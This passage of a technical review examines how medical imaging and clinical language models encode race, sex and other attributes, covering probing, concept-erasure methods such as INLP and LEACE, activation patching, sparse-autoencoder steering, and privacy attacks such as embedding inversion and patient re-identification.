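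Probe scores are also a poor guide to subgroup gaps when model designs differ. Gupta, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models*, trained disease classifiers on different layers of RAD-DINO, a frozen chest X-ray model. Race was hardest to predict from the early layers, with an AUROC of about 0.87, compared with 0.95 from the late ones. Yet classifiers trained on the early layers had some of the largest subgroup gaps, as did those trained on an evenly spaced set of layers that encoded race almost as strongly as the late ones. The study compared only four combinations of layers in one model and measured gaps in AUROC, not in error rates, but its results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that stronger encoding means more unfairness.

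### Gaps that don't need a shortcut

If a gap can exist without a shortcut, it must have other possible causes. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways patient groups can differ in a dataset.

A disease may be more common in one group than in another. Suppose a certain shadow on an X-ray is four times as common in patients with effusion as in patients without it. If 10% of a group have effusion, a patient from that group with the shadow has a 31% chance of effusion. If 30% do, the chance is 63%. A model that estimates both risks correctly and flags everyone above 50% will flag only the patient from the group with the 30% rate, even if the two patients' images are identical. The model needs to encode group membership to do this, and its error rates will be unequal, but its estimates are right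 as long as the groups' rates of effusion stay at 10% and 30%.

Yang and colleagues tested whether prevalence explained the gaps they found by resampling the test set so that the groups matched in age, race and disease rates. Some gaps shrank, but others remained. Prevalence could still have contributed to the remaining gaps, because the networks learned from training data in which disease rates differed between groups.

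**Presentation.** A disease may look different, or be harder to see, in one group. *No Fair Lunch* (2023), a paper on dataset bias in medical imaging, points out that if this difference is biological, a model may be unable to detect the disease equally well in everyone. A gap in accuracy is then weak evidence that the model is biased.

Doctors or labelling software may apply different standards to different groups when they annotate data. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (Stanley, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) simulated this by deliberately mislabelling mammograms from one group. In one experiment, the mislabelled group was the larger one, and the network could easily distinguish it from the other. The network's true positive rate for that group was 0.898 when the validation set (the images developers use to tune a model) had correct labels, and 0.518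 when its labels were biased too.

Encoding matters here, and *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) gives a formula that helps to explain why. For an image $x$, a label $y$ and a group $a$,

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_a p(y \mid x, a)\, p(a \mid x)$$

If the image makes the patient's group obvious, $p(a \mid x)$ is close to 0 or 1, and the model can learn a separate rule for each group. If doctors underdiagnosed one group, the model can then learn to miss disease in that group specifically. If the image contains little information about the group, the wrong labels affect the model's predictions for everyone. How easily a network can recognise the group varies a lot. *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification* (2023) reports AUROCs from 0.642, for sex from retinal photographs, to 0.986.

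A larger survey of models suggests that many race gaps arise when a hospital sets the threshold for a positive result. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) fitted 117 chest X-ray classifiers to features from nine frozen public models and used one threshold per classifier for all patients. In MIMIC-CXR, 107 of the 117 had significantly different false positive rates between race groups, with a median difference of 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the condition. In CheXpert, 54 did, with a median difference of 6. None had a significant race gap in AUROC within either hospital. The pattern held for another 299 classifiers, including some built on models trained with racially balanced data and some built on a model with random weights.

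So the classifiers seemed to rank patients within each group about equally well but give some groups higher scores overall. Either differences in prevalence or a shortcut can produce this pattern. If a classifier adds the same amount to every Black patient's score, the AUROC among Black patients stays the same and only the error rates change, so comparing AUROCs can't distinguish the two explanations. The test also had limited power and could have missed a race gap in AUROC of up to about 0.08 in MIMIC-CXR.

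### Why a representation without demographics can still be unfair

Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues (2023), in *Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?*, argue that a representation from which no probe can predict race or sex is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Such a representation would be the obvious remedy if encoding caused unequal errors.

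Suppose the representations of men and women have exactly the same distribution. The last layer sees only the representation, so it must flag the same share of men as of women. For breast cancer that would be absurd. More generally, let $q$ be the share of patients the model flags in each group, and let $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$ be the shares who are ill. If $q$ differs from $\pi_0$, at least $|q - \pi_0|$ of the patients in that group get a wrong answer, and the same holds for the other group. The two error rates therefore satisfy

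$$e_0 + e_1 \ge |q - \pi_0| + |q - \pi_1| \ge |\pi_0 - \pi_1|$$

In CheXpert, the effusion label is about 8 percentage points less common on Black patients' scans than on other patients', so the two groups' error rates would have to add up to at least 8 points. That minimum is modest, but it rises with the difference in prevalence, and the formula allows all of the error to fall on one group.

A developer can avoid this by requiring the representations to match only among patients with the same diagnosis. The model can then flag the groups at different rates, and its error rates will be equal across groups. Petersen and colleagues object to this version too. If ill patients in one group tend to have more severe disease, the model can match the groups only by giving a mild case in one the same representation as a severe case in the other. It would then appear neutral while treating similar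 patients differently.

They add that encoding might even help. Recorded race is a crude administrative category, whereas a model that works from the image could, in principle, detect just the relevant physiology and measure it in degrees. This might suit patients who don't fit the categories. They call this a highly idealised view.

Three years later, Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, tested the argument on five tabular datasets and on CheXpert. To create a large difference in prevalence, they removed half of the positive cases from one group. The table shows results for a Dutch census dataset and for detecting oedema (fluid in the lungs) from X-rays, with sex as the attribute.

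| Data | Training | Probe AUROC | Model AUROC | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch census | Ordinary | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Dutch census | Attribute removed | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Dutch census | Removed within each outcome | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Oedema | Ordinary | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.10 |
| Oedema | Attribute removed | 0.62 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Oedema | Removed within each outcome | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.02 |

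The census data support the theory. When the probe did little better than guessing, the model became much less accurate and its gap grew sixfold. On the X-rays, the same kind of training halved the gap with almost no loss of accuracy. But the difference between the sexes in how often a positive result was correct rose from 0.08 to 0.16.

Parikh and colleagues point out that no method removed the attribute completely. They suggest that earlier studies found benefits because those studies' methods also left some of it in place. They recommend reducing the encoding to the lowest level that keeps the model accurate and fair.

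### Why less encoding may still help at a new hospital

Jones and colleagues offer a reason for expecting removal to help in some places and not in others. They separate the image features caused by the disease from those caused by the attribute, such as a skin lesion and the pigment around it. Suppose a model that removes the attribute is better than ordinary training because it drops something ordinary training would have encoded. If ordinary training keeps only useful information, the attribute must have helped to predict the labels in the training data. If removing it also doesn't reduce performance on the test data, the attribute must be useless there. It can't be useful in one set and useless in the other if the training and test patients come from the same distribution, so removal can be worthwhile only when a pattern in the training data disappears when the model is used.

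The proof depends on an idealisation, since real networks keep plenty of useless information. Glocker and colleagues' photograph network, for example, encoded race as strongly as the disease networks did. The experiments still agree with the prediction. Across 11 combinations of medical image dataset and attribute, adversarial removal left accuracy the same or lower when training and test data matched. When the researchers biased the training data and tested on unbiased data, removal helped the disadvantaged group, mainly where the disease looked different between groups and the attribute was easy to recognise. Where the attribute was hard to recognise, removal made both groups worse off.

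This fits a result from Yang and colleagues that is also the best reply to Petersen's argument. They tested eight rules that a developer with data from only one hospital could use to choose a network that will be fair at others, considering only networks with good overall accuracy. Choosing the network with the smallest gap at the original hospital gave less fair results at other hospitals than choosing the one whose representation encoded the attribute least. Adversarial training also gave the smallest average gap at new hospitals. Both can be right, because Petersen argues against removing every trace of an attribute, while Yang and colleagues compared networks that encoded more or less of it.

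The reported P value for the selection rule, about $10^{-93}$, makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The comparison covers 42 combinations of outside dataset, label and attribute. With 42 results on each side, the test used can't produce a P value below about $10^{-24}$, however consistent the results are. The test presumably compared 1,000 random resamplings of those results, and resampling more often can make such a P value arbitrarily small. The 42 combinations also share the same networks and five datasets, so they aren't independent.

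Only eight of the 42 combinations involve race, alone or together with sex, because CheXpert is the only one of the five outside collections that records it. The other 34 concern age or sex. A developer choosing between otherwise similar networks has some reason to prefer the one that encodes age or sex less, but the evidence that weaker encoding of race helps at a new hospital comes only from networks moved from Boston to Stanford.

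## Experiments that remove or alter the attribute

To find out whether a model uses race, a tester can remove the information about race from the representation's 1,024 numbers, pass the rest to the model's last layer, and compare the new predictions with the old ones. If the predictions don't change, the last layer wasn't using what the tester removed.

In the earlier example with two numbers, the disease score is $h_1 + h_2$, and $\delta$ is the difference between a woman's numbers and those of a man with identical lungs. If $\delta = (1, -1)$, the tester can hide sex by replacing both numbers with their average, which leaves every disease score unchanged. If $\delta = (1, 1)$, hiding sex means removing the sum itself, and every patient then gets the same disease score. A probe gives the same result in both cases, but removing sex changes the disease scores only in the second.

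In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed one grammatical property at a time from BERT's final representations and counted how often the model still predicted the right word. Any damage to a representation can spoil predictions, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. In another control, they gave the model back the property's true value and retrained its output layer, to check that they hadn't removed much else.

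A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, compared with 59% for always guessing the most common answer. After this information was removed, BERT still predicted words with 94% accuracy. A probe identified parts of speech 92% of the time. Removing that information cut word accuracy from 94% to 62%, while random deletion cut it only to 90%. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in word accuracy after removal (0.085), though six is a small sample.

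### Iterative nullspace projection

The researchers removed the properties with a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had introduced, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). To remove sex from an X-ray model's representations, it works as follows:

1. Fit a linear probe for sex, with weights $w$.
2. From each patient's representation $h$, subtract the part that lies along $w$:

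$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\, w$$

3. Every patient now has $w \cdot h' = 0$, so this probe gives everyone the same score. Fit a new probe to the altered representations. It will usually still beat chance, because many directions carry some information about sex.
4. Remove the new probe's direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the more common sex.

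Ravfogel and colleagues tested erasure on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent single words. Before erasure, a linear classifier could separate words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of erasure, its accuracy was 49.3%.

Each round deletes at least one more direction. Removing each word's grammatical role from BERT required deleting 738 of its 768 directions. BERT's accuracy at predicting words then fell to 7%, but deleting 738 random directions lowered it to 12%, so the result is weak evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles.

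### LEACE and equal group averages

*LEACE* (2023) describes least-squares concept erasure, which needs to remove only one direction for an attribute with two groups. It relies on the fact that linear probes can do no better than guessing if and only if both groups have the same average representation.

To see why, take any linear probe. Its average score for a group equals its score for the group's average representation:

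$$\mathbb{E}[w \cdot h + b \mid A = a] = w \cdot \mu_a + b$$

If $\mu_1 = \mu_0$, the probe gives women and men the same average score. Individual scores can still vary around that average, but this variation doesn't, on average, move them toward the correct answer, and a confident mistake raises the cross-entropy loss more than an equally confident correct prediction lowers it. The probe therefore has the lowest loss when it gives everyone the same score. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ differ, a probe with small weights pointing along the difference has a lower loss than any constant score.

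LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps. It whitens the representations, which means rescaling them so that they vary equally in all directions. It then removes the direction that separates the two averages, and finally reverses the rescaling. For two groups, this simplifies to

$$h' = h - s(h)\,\delta, \qquad s(h) = \frac{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h - \mu)}{\delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

Here $\delta = \mu_1 - \mu_0$, $\mu$ is the average over all patients, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. The score $s(h)$ is a linear probe, scaled so that its averages for the two groups differ by 1. Subtracting $s(h)$ times $\delta$ therefore makes the two groups' average representations equal, and it changes the representations less than any other linear transformation that does so.

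The choice of erasure method can change the conclusion. When the LEACE researchers repeated the part-of-speech experiment on each layer of BERT, INLP removed 360 directions and a linear classifier still did better than guessing, while LEACE removed 17. The damage to BERT's predictions peaked at layer 6 with INLP and at layer 11 with LEACE. The researchers doubted that the INLP result reflected parts of speech at all, because INLP had deleted hundreds of directions.

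The LEACE paper also tests the method on a fairness problem, predicting people's professions from BERT's representations of their short biographies. Erasing gender lowered accuracy from 79.3% to 77.3% and reduced the typical gap between men's and women's true positive rates from 0.198 to 0.084. But refitting the profession classifier to the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1% and widened the gap again to 0.158. A hospital that erases an attribute and then lets a vendor train its own classifier could lose much of the fairness gain in the same way.

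### Why a non-linear probe still succeeds

Two groups can have the same average and still be easy to tell apart. In the earlier example where sex shows only in whether two numbers match, each number can have the same average for women and men. LEACE would then change nothing, and a small neural network could still identify every patient's sex. In the word-embedding experiment, a network with one hidden layer recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy after INLP had reduced the linear classifier's accuracy to chance.

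Erasing everything a non-linear classifier could use is much harder. The *LEACE* paper notes that transformations fitted to defeat one kind of non-linear classifier don't work well against others. It conjectures that no general method can erase all of this information without damaging the rest of the representation, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose.

This matters more for privacy than for studying a diagnosis, because erasing the linear signal for sex just before a linear last layer is a reasonable test of whether that layer uses sex.

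Erasure can also remove too much. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) reports that probes rely on features that correlate with the attribute, even in a set-up designed to prevent it. For example, a direction that predicts sex may also carry information about heart size. If a model gets worse after a tester removes that direction, the model may have been using heart size rather than sex.

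### 24 attributes in 230,697 chest X-rays

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim and colleagues used the same frozen embeddings to measure how strongly patient characteristics were encoded, how much removing them reduced performance, and how large the gaps between subgroups were. They used 230,697 frontal X-rays of 60,518 patients from MIMIC-CXR and six models not trained on that collection. Four models were trained on everyday images, one on biomedical images and one on chest X-rays from another hospital system.

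The 24 attributes were age, sex, body mass index, race (Black or White) and 20 diagnoses from the patients' hospital records. There were ten findings to detect, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lung. For each of the 1,440 combinations of attribute, finding and model, the researchers did the following:

1. They fitted a linear regression that predicted the embedding from the attribute.
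2. They subtracted the predicted part, which for a two-group attribute is essentially the difference between the group averages.
3. They trained a new logistic regression to detect the finding from what remained.
4. They recorded how far the AUROC had fallen.

The table shows averages over all models and findings. The association column gives the average distance of the log odds ratio from 0. The odds ratio compares the odds of a finding in patients with and without the attribute, and its logarithm is 0 if there is no association.

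| Attribute | Probe AUROC | Association with findings | AUROC lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.09 | under 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.24 | 0.0015 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.38 | 0.018 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.35 | 0.011 |
| Anaemia | 0.672 | 0.28 | 0.009 |

Sex was the easiest attribute to detect, but removing it barely reduced performance. Removing heart failure, which was harder to detect, reduced performance the most, presumably because heart failure enlarges the heart and causes fluid to build up, both of which the models have to detect. Removing age, which the embeddings also encoded strongly, reduced performance by 0.012.

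The strength of the association explained about half of the variation in cost. Among the 22 attributes with two categories, adding the probe score explained only 0.6 percentage points more, although probe score and cost had a rank correlation of about 0.5. The order of the attributes was nearly identical in all six models, so it seems to depend more on the patients and their diagnoses than on how developers built the models.

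The small drop in performance after removing race means that a classifier can detect these findings almost equally well without the linear signal for race, but it doesn't quite prove that the original classifier ignored race. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, and the new one may have found a substitute. Gains and losses could also cancel out and leave the AUROC unchanged, just as they could leave accuracy equal in the mammography study.

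### A race gap that removal didn't close

Kim and colleagues defined the race gap as the difference between the highest and lowest AUROC among White, Black, Asian and other patients. It averaged 0.069 across the six main models and three more chest X-ray models whose training data overlapped with the test data. In the six main models alone, removing race changed the gap only from 0.071 to 0.070. Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation widened it to 0.079, whether or not race was also removed. The researchers suggest that losing the cardiac information made the classifier worse by different amounts in different groups.

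They also removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together, which lowered the overall AUROC by 0.026 but left the gaps between sexes and age groups unchanged on average. The gap for fluid around the lung shrank from 0.018 to 0.006, while the gap for collapsed lung tissue grew from 0.031 to 0.038.

The true race gap is probably smaller than 0.069. Each group's average AUROC was between 0.752 and 0.767, so no group was consistently much worse off. The best and worst of four groups will differ by chance, especially when some groups are small, and removing race can't close that part of the gap. The researchers acknowledge that chance contributes to the gap. They point out that its confidence interval excludes zero, but this is weak evidence of a real gap, because the difference between the highest and lowest scores can't be negative.

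AUROC may also miss an effect of removing an attribute. Lotfinia and colleagues found race gaps in false positives but not in AUROC, and removing race could likewise change only the false positives. Kim and colleagues found gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in false positive rates between age and race groups, but they report removal results only for AUROC gaps.

They list three main limits:

- They removed only linear information. Afterwards a small neural network could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with 0.91. They repeated the test for five attributes with a non-linear eraser, and sex and race still cost the least.
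- They kept the models frozen, but hospitals often use fine-tuned ones. In a single trial, fine-tuning compressed one model's representations considerably, so the results might not carry over.
- The diagnoses came from one Boston hospital with many intensive-care patients. A check on CheXpert also found that removing race cost almost nothing and left a race gap, but that collection has no linked diagnosis codes, so nobody has tested the ranking of diagnoses elsewhere.

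### What a loss of accuracy means

When removing age information does lower accuracy, the model may have been using age as a shortcut, or the image features that show age may also show disease. *Shortcut or Overlap?* separates these explanations by matching patients with and without the disease on age and sex. Age then no longer predicts the diagnosis, so removing it lowers accuracy only if features that show disease are lost too.

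Across six foundation models and three datasets, erasing sex and age lowered disease AUROC in every setting. After patients were matched on both attributes, any remaining drop was too small for the test to detect, which suggests the original drop came from shortcuts rather than shared biology. Matching only on age would have made some sex shortcuts look like biology. The drop of 0.012 that Kim and colleagues found for age may also come from shortcuts, since they didn't match their patients this way.

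### Patching gender into a language model

Instead of removing information, a tester can put it in. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this method, activation patching, as a test of whether a signal is sufficient to produce a behaviour. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a short text, such as "The patient is Male", and save the numbers that one layer computes for the word "Male".
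2. Run the model on a second text that doesn't mention gender.
3. When the model reaches the same layer, overwrite the numbers for one token with the saved ones, and let the model finish.
4. Check whether the output has changed.

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan and colleagues did this with OLMo-7B-Instruct, an openly available language model. They asked it to write short descriptions of patients with various conditions. Of the multiple sclerosis patients it described, 94% were women, compared with about 76% in American studies.

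To find where the model stores gender, they patched each layer and token in turn and calculated

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_*(\text{Male}) - p(\text{Male})}{1 - p(\text{Male})}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the word "Male" before patching and $p_*$ the probability afterwards. A score of 1 means the patch made "Male" certain. The score peaked in a middle layer, layer 18, at the last piece of the condition's name.

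Patching there at normal strength didn't reliably change the patient's gender, but doubling the saved numbers made every patient in 1,000 descriptions male without making the text less fluent. Numbers saved from the word "prostate" had the same effect, so the model represents maleness when it reads about prostate cancer, even if the text doesn't mention a man.

The model's representation of race was less concentrated in particular layers than its representation of gender. Among the patients the model generated, 74% of those with hepatitis B were Asian and 69% of those with sarcoidosis were Black. Patching layer 4 or layers 18 to 20 changed these shares, but the effect was smaller than that of the gender patch. Patching several neighbouring layers together worked better than patching one.

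The researchers then took 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety, replaced words such as "she" with "patient", and asked the model whether each patient was at risk of depression. The female patch produced a yes 3.5 percentage points more often than the male patch. The Black patch produced a yes about 8 points more often than the White patch, though the gap varied widely between prompts.

The patching experiment by Ahsan and colleagues shows that OLMo's answer depends on gender and race when someone inserts them. It doesn't show that the model would infer them from a note and use them on its own, and the patch was twice as strong as the signal the model computes itself. The experiment covered one model and a few prompts, and other models may differ. *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) reports that when language models guessed race from indirect cues in clinical text, Qwen and Llama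 most often mistook White patients for Asian, while Mistral most often mistook them for Black.

### Finding race with a sparse autoencoder

Patching requires the tester to know which text to copy from, but a sparse autoencoder can reveal associations that nobody thought to look for. It is a second network that rewrites each representation as a much longer list of numbers, called latents, almost all of which are zero for any one token. It is trained to rebuild the original representation from the few nonzero latents. Researchers then examine the text that activates a latent and label the latent with a description, such as "mentions of surgery".

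Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, used autoencoders with about 16,000 latents on the 2-billion-weight and 9-billion-weight versions of Google's Gemma 2 model. They ran discharge summaries from MIMIC-III through the models, recorded each latent's highest value in each summary, and fitted a linear probe for race. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race.

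In both models, the most predictive latent responded to phrases such as "African American". On its own it distinguished Black from White patients with an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It also responded to pregnancy complications that are more common in Black patients, and to cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds.

To check whether this latent affects the output, they "steered" the model by raising the latent's value, converting the latents back into a representation, and letting the model continue. They gave it 500 hospital summaries and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering raised the share of yes answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 points in the larger one. Steering with a latent for White patients changed that share by −1 and 9 points, respectively. The models also had to explain their answers,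 and none of the explanations mentioned race.

These effects are large, but they may not come from race alone. The latent also responds to incarceration and gunshot wounds, so raising it may introduce those concepts directly rather than through race.

Ahsan and Wallace next tried to reduce bias by setting the latent to zero. They asked the models to invent patients with conditions that activate the latent, and counted how many of the patients were Black. For comparison, they tried instructing the models to avoid stereotyped demographics.

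| Condition | Model | Unchanged | With instruction | Latent set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Smaller | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| Gestational hypertension | Smaller | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | Larger | 99% | 84% | 73% |

This worked better than the instruction, but the advantage disappeared on more realistic tasks. The models had to judge from a hospital summary whether a patient was at risk of a condition, or decide whether to give pain medication. In all five tests, changing only the stated race shifted the model's preference between yes and no. Setting seven or nine race-related latents to zero didn't affect the racial difference in three tests and reduced it slightly in the other two. An instruction not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four tests, although it overcorrected in the cocaine test. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in real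 notes race may be spread out and mixed with clinical concepts, so that removing it would also remove medical information.

### Erasing an attribute before sharing embeddings

Concept erasure is an appealing privacy defence because a hospital can apply it to existing embeddings without retraining the model, whereas Liu and colleagues retrained theirs with gradient reversal. The hospital fits the eraser on its own patients, transforms every embedding in the same way, and shares the results. The defence targets attribute inference, not membership inference.

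He and colleagues found a mathematical obstacle. Suppose a hospital shares X-ray embeddings for detecting pneumothorax and wants to hide which patients have a chest tube. It would like all three of the following to be true:

- Overall, no linear probe can detect a tube.
- Among patients with the same diagnosis, no linear probe can detect a tube.
- A linear probe can still detect pneumothorax.

If tubes are more common in patients with pneumothorax, or less common, these can't all be true. The proof needs only averages:

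1. Take any linear score computed from the embeddings. By the condition behind LEACE, hiding the tube from linear probes within each diagnosis means that patients with and without a tube have the same average score if their diagnosis is the same. Call this average $g_1$ for patients with pneumothorax and $g_0$ for the others.
2. In He and colleagues' data, 88% of images with a tube show a pneumothorax. The average score for images with a tube is therefore $0.88\,g_1 + 0.12\,g_0$.
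3. Only 11% of images without a tube show one, so their average score is $0.11\,g_1 + 0.89\,g_0$.
4. The difference between the two averages is $0.77\,(g_1 - g_0)$.
5. Hiding the tube overall means that this difference must be zero, so $g_1 = g_0$. The score then has the same average for patients with and without pneumothorax. Since this is true of every linear score, no linear probe can detect pneumothorax better than by guessing.

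In the general case, the difference in how common the diagnosis is between the two groups replaces the 0.77. The argument fails only if that difference is zero. Otherwise, a hospital that hides the attribute overall must either lose the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave a linear signal for the attribute within at least one diagnosis group.

### The chest-tube case and an eraser for each diagnosis

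LEACE, the eraser used in the earlier chest-tube case, left tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis and made pneumothorax harder to detect. A variant proposed by He and colleagues, task-conditional LEACE, hides the tube only among patients with the same diagnosis.

To fit the eraser, the hospital needs tube and pneumothorax labels for its own patients. It compares the average embeddings of patients with and without a tube, once among those with pneumothorax and once among the others. These comparisons give up to two directions, which the eraser removes after whitening the embeddings. The eraser leaves the difference that exists only because tubes and pneumothorax tend to occur together. The hospital can then apply the same transformation to new patients without knowing either label.

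The table gives AUROCs for embeddings from RAD-DINO on patients whose images had not helped to fit the eraser or the classifiers.

| What the classifier predicts | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, same diagnosis, logistic regression | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
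| Tube, same diagnosis, stronger attack | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The attacks in the last two rows were also given the diagnosis. LEACE did the most harm to linear detection of pneumothorax in patients with a tube. The AUROC for telling their images from those with neither a pneumothorax nor a tube fell from about 0.95 to 0.61, because LEACE forces the average scores of patients with and without tubes to be equal.

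The new method recovers about three quarters of the linear probe's loss and leaks about as much within each diagnosis as LEACE does. An audit that pooled all patients would rate it worse than LEACE, at 0.857 against 0.804, because the pooled score includes what the diagnosis already reveals. The new method does not protect better than LEACE, and a neural network can still detect tubes after either kind of erasure.

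Another defence subtracts the part of the embedding that a regression on the attribute predicts, much as Kim and colleagues did. It made the tube easier to detect among patients with the same diagnosis, raising a neural network's AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. The overall difference between patients with and without tubes is partly due to pneumothorax, so subtracting all of it creates a new difference between those with and without tubes in the same diagnosis group.

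The medical evidence covers one pair of labels in one hospital's data. Only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax, so there was little data for fitting the within-diagnosis eraser in that group. He and colleagues also tested 85 pairs of attributes in photographs of celebrities' faces. The new method had a clear advantage only where the two attributes were strongly associated, and its advantage across all pairs failed the statistical test the researchers had set in advance.

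Race is only weakly associated with most chest X-ray findings. The difference in effusion labels between Black and other patients in CheXpert is about 8 points, compared with 77 for tubes. If a hospital erased race from those embeddings, the proof would still apply, but the conflict would be about a tenth as large. The bigger problem would be that a neural network can still recover an attribute after linear erasure. In the face photographs, LEACE left at least 91% of the leakage among people with the same value of the permitted attribute. For recipients who might use non-linear attacks, He and colleagues recommend either a non-linear eraser that works within each diagnosis, which they don't provide, or controls outside the embeddings, such as restricted access and data use agreements.

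## Privacy attacks on clinical representations

A recipient who fits a probe to a hospital's embeddings to predict each patient's sex is carrying out an attribute inference attack. Comparing the probe's score with that of imputation measures what the attack gains. But an attacker may instead want the text of a note, the patient's identity, or proof that a patient's record was used to train a model. If probe scores also rose and fell with those risks, a hospital could check for all of them with one simple test.

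### Attributes outside the task

Song and Shmatikov (2019) made the early case for concern in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*. They trained networks on simple tasks and gave a simulated attacker the representations, access to the network, and a labelled dataset half the size of the training data. One network used the medical records of over 55,000 patients, excluding age, to predict whether a patient's score on the Charlson index, an estimate of mortality, was above zero. The attacker tried to infer which of nine age ranges each patient was in.

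The researchers also tried to hide the attribute during training, which they called censoring. One method was adversarial, like the gradient reversal that Liu and colleagues used on a summariser. The other limited how much information the representation could keep about the input as a whole. The table shows how often the attacker inferred the attribute correctly.

| Network's task | Hidden attribute | Guessing | No censoring | Adversarial | Limited information |
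|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charlson index above zero | Patient's age range | 16.0% | 32.5% | 32.0% | 26.6% |
| Gender from a face | Race | 42.5% | 62.2% | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| Indoor or outdoor scene | Type of scene | 1.4% | 31.0% | 12.6% | 2.3% |

Song and Shmatikov concluded that censoring can't suppress this information. That conclusion is fair for the medical records, where adversarial censoring lowered the network's own accuracy from 84.3% to 80.2% and barely hindered the attacker. It is too strong for the scenes, where the second method reduced the attack to little better than guessing and lowered the network's accuracy by only 1.6 points.

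The attacker could also recover some of the race signal after censoring. This involved training an uncensored network on the labelled data, then learning a transformation that made the censored representations resemble that network's. The accuracy for race rose from 53.3% to 59.4%. A transformation can't add information about the patient, so the censoring had left this signal in the representations and only made it harder to use.

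A gender network trained only on faces of one race encoded race almost as strongly as one trained on faces of all races, with attack accuracies between 60.8% and 62.0%. Glocker and colleagues later found the same in X-ray networks trained only on White patients. A developer can't censor an attribute that doesn't vary in the training data, because the adversary has nothing to learn from.

However, the medical experiment doesn't separate what the attacker learned about age from the network from what illness reveals about age anyway, because the attacker didn't have to beat a classifier that predicted age directly from the other 111 or so facts in the record. The researchers also tested whether someone could convert the finished network into an age predictor with little data. For the medical records, the converted network did no better than a new one trained from scratch.

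### Recovering the text behind an embedding

An embedding of a note discloses far more than one attribute if someone can reconstruct the text from it. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, recovered 50% to 70% of the input words from popular sentence embeddings. Later methods use a language model to guess the text, embed the guess, compare it with the target embedding and correct the guess. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that the strongest result from 2023 was exact recovery of 92% of 32-token passages.

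Elaasar and Lopes applied this method to three embedding models, two of them commercial services. They used 800 health-related and 800 general prompts, each 60 to 80 characters long. For the most exposed model, the method recovered 47.4% of the health-related prompts exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing, compared with 24.5% of the general ones. For the least exposed model, the figures were 14.8% and 11.1%. The health-related prompts may have been easier to recover because many follow a formula such as "What are the symptoms of".

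These prompts were one-line questions, not clinical notes. A discharge summary may run to thousands of words, so a single vector can hold much less information about each one. The study also didn't measure whether the method recovered names, dates or diagnoses. Its results still show that being a list of numbers doesn't make a text embedding anonymous.

Keeping the embedding model secret may not protect the data much. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated text embeddings from one model's format into another's without matching pairs of embeddings or access to the original model. Someone holding only a database of vectors could then classify the underlying documents and infer attributes.

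A race probe is a poor test of whether someone could recover identifying text from a hospital's note embeddings. The recipient may be able to recover a sentence that identifies the patient even if the probe fails to predict race. The probe may also succeed by detecting a vague pattern of vocabulary that isn't enough to reconstruct any line of the notes.

### Matching two scans of the same person

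Medical images can also identify patients. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to judge whether two chest X-rays came from the same person, and it reached an AUROC of 0.994. Because they trained the network specifically for this task, the result shows that X-rays contain identifying information, but not whether a general-purpose model retains it.

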